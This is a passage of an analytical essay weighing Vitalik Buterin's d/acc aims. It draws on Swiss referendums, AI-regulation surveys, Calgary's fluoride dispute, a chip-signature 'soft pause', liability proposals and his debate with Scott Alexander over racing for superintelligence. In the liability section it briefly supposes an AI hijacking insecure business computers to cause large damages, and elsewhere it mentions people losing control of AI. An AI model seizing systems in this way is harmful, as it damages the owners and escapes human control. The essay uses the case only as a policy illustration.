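By contrast, voters upheld the Covid-19 law in all three referendums that its opponents forced. The law covered financial aid as well as public health measures.

| Vote | Question | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | Ban research on modified animals and patents on modified organisms | 33% |
| November 2005 | Ban genetically modified plants and animals from farms for five years | 55.7% |
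| June 2021 | Keep the Covid-19 law | 60.2% |
| November 2021 | Keep changes to the law, including the basis for Covid certificates | 62.0% |
| June 2023 | Extend parts of the law until mid-2024 | 61.9% |

The November 2021 vote is the clearest test of support for a defense, because by then people needed a certificate to enter a restaurant and the campaign centered on the certificate. The June vote was at least as much about money for businesses and workers.

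None of these votes delayed the response to the virus. The Swiss constitution lets parliament put an urgent law into force immediately. If enough citizens demand a vote, the law lapses after a year unless the voters approve it. The Covid-19 law took effect in September 2020, and the first vote came almost nine months later. By contrast, nobody could plant genetically modified crops until the authorities gave permission, and each extension postponed that permission.

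A government could adopt air filters or emergency vaccines first and answer to voters within a year, because the country can stop using them if it changes its mind. That procedure doesn't suit a technology that could cause a catastrophe before the vote. A differential plan could let governments act first on some technologies and require a vote first on others, but someone would still have to decide which procedure applies to a new invention.

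### What the public wants from AI

Most people seem to want more caution on AI than companies and governments have shown. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, surveyed more than 3,000 American adults. Eighty percent chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then develops more slowly, and 9 percent chose developing AI as fast as possible, even if that means fewer rules.

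The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. It reported that a combined 64 percent thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never exist. Only 5 percent supported fast development with little regulation. The institute has an interest in the answer, but the result is consistent with Gallup's.

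AI experts seem nearly as cautious as the public. In April 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that 58 percent of American adults, and 56 percent of the AI experts it surveyed, worried more that their government would regulate AI too little than too much. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries, and 70 percent thought AI needs regulation.

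Buterin's nine small polls had similar results, and these surveys aren't biased toward his followers. On AI, the democratic and differential readings may agree more than Gitcoin's experience suggests, because voters would slow down the technology that Buterin fears most.

But these questions covered AI as a whole. Respondents were not asked whether a model that finds and repairs software flaws should wait as long as a model that can act on its own. Someone who wants rules even if they slow AI down has not said whether hospitals should get their security tools later. A general slowdown could delay those tools too, as the Swiss ban delays the potatoes.

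People can also ask for safety in a survey without giving anything up. In September 2012, polls found that about 60 percent of Californians favored labeling genetically modified food. Food and seed companies then spent heavily on ads warning of higher grocery bills, and in November the labeling measure lost with 48.6 percent of the vote. Support for AI rules might shrink in the same way once a campaign warns voters what the rules would cost them. But all four surveys predate Anthropic's April 2026 decision to withhold Mythos Preview, and people who have since heard what such models can do may be more worried.

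### Fluoride in Calgary

Buterin hopes to avoid compulsion by building protection into public infrastructure, so that people are safer without having to do anything. He writes that Balvi was inspired by the nineteenth-century engineers who defeated cholera by cleaning up drinking water. Water systems are a good test of this hope, because a city cannot add something to the water for only the residents who want it.

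Adding small amounts of fluoride to water reduces tooth decay. An American city first tried it in 1945. Voters in Calgary, Canada, rejected it repeatedly from 1957 and did not approve it until 1989. In 2011 the city council stopped adding fluoride without holding another vote, partly because the equipment needed expensive repairs. Edmonton, a similar city in the same province, kept adding it.

Seven or eight years later, Lindsay McLaren and colleagues examined the teeth of children about seven years old in both cities. In Calgary 64.8 percent had decay in their baby teeth, compared with 55.1 percent in Edmonton. The cities may differ in other ways, but the study persuaded many people in Calgary. In October 2021 about 62 percent of voters supported bringing fluoride back, and it returned to the water in June 2025, after the city rebuilt the equipment.

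Calgary's voters delayed water fluoridation, a cheap protection, for decades, so the worry about democratic control is justified. But it was their representatives who later removed it, and the voters restored it once they could see the effects of removing it. Voters can learn this way only when the harm is gradual and reversible and they have another city to compare with. Fluoridation is still disputed elsewhere. Some researchers suspect that fluoride at higher concentrations affects children's brains, and in 2025 Utah and Florida stopped their cities from adding it to the water.

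### Does consent make a defense last?

A supporter of democratic decisions can concede that they are sometimes slow but argue that people are more likely to keep up a defense they have agreed to. The economists Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman tested part of this idea in a 2010 paper. Small groups played a game in which each player could gain by cheating the others, and voted on whether to introduce a fine for cheating. A computer sometimes ignored the vote and decided at random. Players cooperated more when their group had chosen the fine than when the computer had imposed it, even among those who had voted for it. The stakes were small, but the design separates the effect of choosing a rule from the effect of what kind of people choose it.

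Evidence from the pandemic is broader and harder to interpret. A 2022 study in *The Lancet* by Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries and territories. Where people trusted their government and one another more, fewer people caught Covid. Among richer countries with enough vaccine, those with more trust also had higher vaccination rates. Trust isn't the same as consent, though, and a country's level of trust usually reflects decades of history.

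Public consent may have helped Denmark vaccinate its people against Covid. In late 2020 its government proposed an epidemic law that would have allowed compulsory vaccination in some circumstances. After weeks of protest outside parliament, the parties dropped that power, and the law they passed in early 2021 let a parliamentary committee block the strictest measures. About four fifths of Danes then took two doses without a general mandate. But Danes already trusted their institutions, so the concession may not have made much difference.

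Switzerland is evidence against a simple link between voting and vaccine uptake. Its citizens approved the Covid-19 law three times, yet only about 70 percent of the population took the vaccine, one of the lower figures in western Europe. Portugal held no such vote and had a vice admiral run its campaign. Vaccination was voluntary, and nearly nine in ten people had a full course. Mills and Rüttenauer found that part of the Swiss uptake came from requiring certificates.

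Elections can also lead a government to cut funding for a defensive technology. In 2020 the American government spent billions of dollars to develop Covid vaccines quickly, and the new mRNA vaccines, which carry instructions for making a piece of the virus, reached patients that December. In August 2025 the health department under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, began winding down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. An elected president had appointed him, so the decision had as much democratic authority as the original spending.

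Consent matters less for protection that people can use on their own. Calgary families could buy fluoride toothpaste throughout the fourteen years when the city added no fluoride to its water. Parents who lose a vote on air filters for the local school can still run one at home, but their children will breathe unfiltered air at school.

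## What Buterin gives up when the four conflict

Calgary had to either put fluoride in its water or leave it out, so some residents were bound to lose. A program with four aims involves similar choices. What Buterin has proposed, funded and refused to support is better evidence of which aim he would give up than his advice to think of defense first, which doesn't settle the question.

### Three signatures a week

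The soft pause is the least typical of Buterin's proposals. He wrote in 2025 that if liability rules proved too weak and something more "muscular" were needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99 percent for one to two years.

Every new industrial AI chip would contain a trusted component that lets it run only if it receives three digital signatures each week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Any one of these bodies could stop the chips by refusing to sign. Laptops and other consumer hardware would be exempt.

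The signers' power is limited mainly because they can't choose whose chips run. A signature isn't tied to a device, so one that works for a data center in Texas works for every data center. Buterin suggests that the chips might also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, which would stop the signers from passing them privately to a favored customer. He prefers this to a law ordering companies to shut down, because governments would soon exempt their own armed forces.

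Requiring all three signatures makes stopping easier than continuing. In an invented example, each body decides independently and refuses to sign 60 percent of the time in a real emergency and 5 percent of the time in a false alarm.

| Signatures needed to keep running | Chance of stopping in a real emergency | Chance of stopping in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 94% | 14% |
| Any two | 65% | 0.7% |
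| Any one | 22% | 0.01% |

Buterin's rule suits someone who fears a missed warning more than a needless stop. But it would let one mistaken body halt most of the world's AI, including the AI that hospitals use, and the other two couldn't overrule it. A government with influence over one body could also threaten to stop the chips. Its own chips would stop too, so carrying out the threat would hurt the United States or China much more than a country with hardly any chips.

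Other features would limit the scheme's reach. Buterin expects strong resistance to extending it to consumer devices, because having to go online every week would be a nuisance. He aims to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent, not all of it, so nobody would have to put kill switches in laptops or force small countries to take part. Inspectors could check the hardware at random. But chips made before the scheme would keep running. If old chips and consumer devices supplied 15 percent of the world's computing power, the pause could cut it by 85 percent at most.

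The pause is defensive and differential, because it gives people time to prepare before the dangerous technology arrives. Buterin thinks a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. To get that year, he accepts a system that any one of three bodies can switch off, which is close to the opposite of "decentralized". He also accepts a slowdown, though the program is named for acceleration, and he doesn't propose a vote on who the three bodies should be.

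By July 2026, Buterin was also proposing "slowdown triggers", according to Srugim's *הקריאה למאסק וצוקרברג*, an Israeli news report. Governments and companies would agree in advance on conditions for slowing development, such as a global pandemic, a sharp rise in unemployment caused by automation, or signs that people were losing control of the technology. Development would otherwise continue as usual. Triggers leave less to the judgment of whoever can order a slowdown, although someone would still have to decide whether automation had caused the unemployment.

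He wanted the agreements to be open to public verification, and he urged Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg to use their platforms to bring countries, companies and researchers together. This is an odd request from someone who wants to disperse power, because it relies on two billionaires' control over so much public conversation, though he asked them for publicity and not decisions.

### Liability instead of permission

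A licensing agency decides in advance who may build something, while liability lets people build it and makes them pay if it causes harm. Buterin objected to AI licensing in 2023 because it would leave the technology to a few developers. His 2025 essay criticizes a related approach, the California bill SB-1047, though it doesn't mention licensing. The bill required safety testing for models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from an existing model. Buterin disagreed with opponents who called it a threat to open source, since the threshold was so high, but he later thought the threshold was the bill's weakness. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for a reported $6 million, and much of the cost of newer models was moving from training to everyday use. Liability doesn't require regulators to predict how developers will build the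 next model.

Buterin would put liability on users first, partly because it would change which products they want. Users who have to pay for harm their AI does will want tools that follow their instructions, which he calls "mecha suits for the human mind", instead of systems that act on their own. He also thinks companies have less reason to demand identity documents, watch their customers or refuse service to whole regions when liability falls closer to the final use.

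He proposes a kind of tax on control for companies that build AI or offer it as a service. They could build things they don't control, but if they kept control, they would have to use some of it, say 20 percent, for public purposes. Someone who publishes an open-weight model gives up most control over it and so would have a smaller obligation. Buterin concedes that liability for companies offering AI as a service wouldn't achieve much if the most powerful models were open, but he expected most of them to be closed.

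Making the duty of care lightest for open-weight models would clearly favor "decentralized" over "defensive". Attackers can run these models without anyone watching, and a British estimate from July 2026 put the best of them only four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks.

His proposal to charge the owners of equipment that an AI takes over avoids this problem, because it applies whether the AI was open or closed. Suppose an AI hijacks poorly secured computers at 1,000 businesses and uses them to do $1 billion of damage, and a court divides the damages equally. Each business owes $1 million. If the chance of this is 1 percent a year, each business's expected cost is $10,000 a year, so an upgrade that prevents it for $5,000 a year is worth buying. Thousands of owners would improve the world's defenses without an agency directing them.

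For a dental practice with only $200,000 to lose, the expected cost is $2,000 a year, so the upgrade isn't worth the money. Buterin recommends liability for equipment owners because owners are more likely than users to be able to pay, but many of the least secure organizations are small. Compulsory insurance might help, since an insurer could insist on the upgrade. Buterin also warns against putting liability everywhere, because small innovators need to work without fear of lawsuits.

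### Open vaccines and closed ones

Balvi, Buterin's fund, pays only for open-source work, which rules out many of the teams most likely to succeed first. His 2025 essay lists vaccines, brain-computer interfaces, wristbands that read muscle signals, eye tracking, anti-aging medicines and hardware as fields where the leading projects are proprietary.

Buterin gives two reasons for preferring openness. Proprietary work has made it harder to win the public's trust, and it encourages people to think "OUR TEAM must win" when the competition that matters is between protective technology and superintelligent AI. The second reason is about timing, so he is claiming that openness serves "differential" as well as "decentralized".

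Buterin's own best example of speed, however, favors proprietary development. In the 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he praised the development of powerful Covid vaccines within a year, using methods that scientists had properly developed only over the previous decade. The most successful of these came from companies that owned the technology and had a great deal of public money. An open-source vaccine that arrived two years after a proprietary one would come too late for many people, however well it spread power afterwards.

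Buterin's funding condition is weaker evidence of his values than it appears. A donor who cared only about speed might also choose open projects, because investors neglect them and a small grant could make more difference there. The condition would show that he prefers openness only if he would turn away a proprietary project that nobody else would fund and that no open project could match.

### The army behind the mountains

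An air-defense battery can shoot down a missile but can't occupy a city, so it is almost purely defensive. Buterin includes missile shields in his chart of defensive technologies, but he has put his money into air quality and vaccines, and he is suspicious of military technology.

Buterin doubts that the strongest power will always be on the right side, and he thinks militaries are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe. He argues that the past half century of biological research shows that militaries are willing to do frightening things and can easily make mistakes. Safety rules seldom apply to them or to the companies that work closely with them.

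This leaves a gap in his account of defense. Switzerland, his favorite example, had an army in its mountains, and Ukraine needs air defenses as well as satellite internet. A small country that followed d/acc and bought only filters, secure computers and spare generators would cope better with an invasion but would not stop one. Buterin could reply that armies don't need his help. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, so a donor's million dollars would do far more for clean air. That is a good reason for donors not to fund missile defense, but it doesn't settle whether supporters of d/acc should want it.

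The same interview helps explain his caution. He had lowered his estimate of the chance that AI leads to something as bad as extinction from about 10 percent to 8 or 9, mainly because progress seemed to have slowed. But he also feared an AI-run world government, a "Big Brother from which there is no escape". Because he feared both, he would distrust any protection against AI that makes an army stronger.

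### Eight years instead of four

In 2026 Buterin talked less about building faster and more about slowing down. In a February post on X, quoted in Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026), he called for "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration of the arrow". He also acknowledged that attackers can exploit open AI models. He suggested running models on people's own devices and using cryptographic proofs to check how the models behave.

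Buterin also debated whether to slow AI down with Verdon, the founder of e/acc, on the a16z crypto podcast in March. According to a report by the news service PANews, relayed by Coinlive, Buterin told Verdon that he didn't oppose artificial general intelligence but thought it would be safer if it took eight years to arrive than if it took four. He argued that more computing power can't speed up progress that takes people's circumstances into account. His example was an American city where some people build advanced technology while others are homeless, which he called "extremely imbalanced acceleration". None of the four "d" words quite covers this concern about who gets left behind.

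In May he discussed "sanctuary technology" in an interview, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026). The hosts describe it as technology that provides safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom or agency. The idea combines "defensive" and "decentralized" but does not cover speed.

Buterin went further in November, just after voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, 28 of which proposed bans or other limits on building (Frances 2026, *Crypto Bubble Check*). Many people in the technology industry were angry at the movement behind the limits. Buterin posted that he didn't share the "strong emotional reaction" and that slowing the growth of computing power seemed "quite net good".

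He gave three reasons for delaying AI and said none of them depended on "doomer arguments". First, the delay would be short, because better algorithms would let today's data centers do in four years, or probably sooner, what bigger ones could do in two. Second, people need the time to prepare for cyberattacks and biological threats. Third, delaying AI by a year would delay science by much less, because research has many other bottlenecks.

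Some invented figures illustrate his claim about algorithms. Suppose better algorithms double what a data center can do each year, and companies would otherwise quadruple the size of their data centers every two years. After two years, the bigger centers could do 4 × 4 = 16 times as much as today's centers can now. If a freeze kept data centers at today's size, better algorithms alone would take four years to reach 16 times, a delay of two years. The delay would grow if the freeze continued, since the bigger centers would reach 256 times after four years and today's centers after eight. At these rates, a lasting freeze halves the speed of progress, which happens to turn a four-year wait for powerful AI into the eight-year wait Buterin preferred in the debate.

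The calculation assumes that progress in algorithms doesn't depend on computing power. If researchers need large data centers to discover better algorithms, a freeze would slow them down too, and the delay would be longer than Buterin expects. A longer delay would strengthen his argument that slowing down gains time, but weaken his claim that it sacrifices little.

The November post is also open to Buterin's own 2025 objection that restraint is unstable because whoever cheats gets ahead. A ban in one American county does not stop construction in the next one, or in China. His reasons for slowing down also concerned only timing and consequences. He agreed with the voters, but he didn't cite the vote itself as a reason to accept the result.

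### Quarreling with a hero

Later that month Buterin had to apply his principles to people he admires. The writer Scott Alexander had published an essay against a strategy he named SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". The blogger thezvi quotes him in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* as saying that its supporters believe safety-minded companies must stop building dangerous AI even if others continue, their employees should quit, and countries should restrict AI even if rivals don't.

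Alexander's first choice is a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A. He thinks it will probably fail, and that the best remaining hope is Plan C, in which careful companies stay ahead. According to Buterin's summary in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), these companies would race to widen their lead, then pause together just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent. They would concentrate on making one system safe and release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up.

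Plan C is differential because it tries to bring about safe superintelligence before the unsafe kind. Its pause would also come at the same critical moment as Buterin's soft pause. Buterin still rejects it, arguing that in practice it amounts to the same thing as a cruder plan in which America races to dominate everyone else, because both assume that "we are the good guys".

Buterin argues against Alexander using a distinction from Alexander's own earlier writing, between asymmetric weapons, which work better for people who are right, and symmetric ones, which work equally well for anybody. Logical debate is asymmetric because true claims are easier to support, while violence is symmetric. A lead in superintelligence is also symmetric, because it would give power to whichever company had it. Buterin adds that in most serious conflicts both sides sincerely believe they are right. If everyone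 who felt sure of being right tried to win by any means, the result would be hard to distinguish from ordinary selfishness. He blames the mistake on a shift in the San Francisco Bay Area's AI circles from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking.

EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he also doubts several of Plan C's practical assumptions, including that the leading company could keep control during a high-pressure race. If several careful companies adopted the plan, each might see the others' weaker safeguards as a threat, and the race would start again among them. He complained, too, that the big companies' plans for sharing AI wealth focus on their own countries and include no way to enforce wider distribution.

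In place of Plan C, he wants defensive AI tools spread widely enough that no organization has a decisive advantage. He also proposes a "transparent sandbox", which would divide a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, among several jurisdictions so that none had the complete model. He expressed sympathy for open-weight laboratories, including those in China, and was impatient with the charge that they are "distillation attackers", or companies that train their models on the answers of other companies' models. He presented SURA as one option for worried employees, alongside leaving quietly or moving to purely beneficial work.

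Alexander's argument still holds in some respects. Splitting a model between rival countries requires a kind of trust, and he turned to Plan C because that trust was missing. And if careful companies stopped and no pause followed, less careful ones would take the lead. Buterin, who claimed only "medium confidence" in any of his argument, makes a stronger case as a warning about what racing does to the people who race than as a plan for a world where nobody else will stop.

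### Is there a consistent order?

The table sets out which aim prevailed in each case and which gave way.

| Choice | What prevailed | What gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Soft pause | Defensive, differential | Decentralized, acceleration |
| Lighter liability for open models | Decentralized | Defensive |
| Open-source condition at Balvi | Decentralized | Differential, if proprietary work is faster |
| Suspicion of military defense | Decentralized | Defensive |
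| Slower growth of data centers | Differential | Acceleration |
| Rejection of Plan C | Decentralized | Differential |

Buterin puts "decentralized" first in four of the five cases. The exception is the soft pause, which he reserves for an emergency. He doesn't seem to put survival above decentralization whenever catastrophe is close, though, because he rejected Plan C, which is also meant for that moment.

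The two differ in the kind of power involved. The three signers can stop everyone's chips, including their own countries', but can't give anyone an advantage. A company that led under Plan C would decide what kind of superintelligence everyone else had to live with. A general, an agency that issues licenses and the owner of a patented vaccine are more like the company, because they can protect some people and leave out others. The holders of a split model are more like the signers, since any of them could prevent its use but none could use it alone.

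Balvi is the exception, since it chooses whom to fund. Buterin can say that rejected applicants are free to look for money elsewhere, and that the open-source condition keeps the fund from controlling what it has paid for.

"Democratic" doesn't appear in the table. If it means free government, it is part of why Buterin distrusts armies and AI monopolies. If it means a way of making decisions, he never has to accept an outcome he considers worse because of it. He supported the voters who wanted fewer data centers because he thought they were right, and he hasn't said what he would do if they had voted to ban vaccine research.

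Critics have mostly objected to one choice at a time. AI safety researchers complained in 2023 that Buterin had no plan for slowing down, and Alexander's supporters could now complain that Buterin would slow down the wrong companies. Nielsen noted that the 2023 essay combined ideas "often thought to be in tension", but more as a description than a complaint.

Buterin's two hardest positions to reconcile both date from November 2026. Early in the month he wanted computing power to grow more slowly so that people could prepare for cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Three weeks later he sided with the laboratories that release powerful models to everyone, including attackers. He could answer that a slower frontier gives everybody more time and that open models stop a few companies from deciding how to use it. But if the leading companies slow down while the open-weight laboratories keep going,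 defenders will have less than four to seven months to fix the flaws that the best models find.
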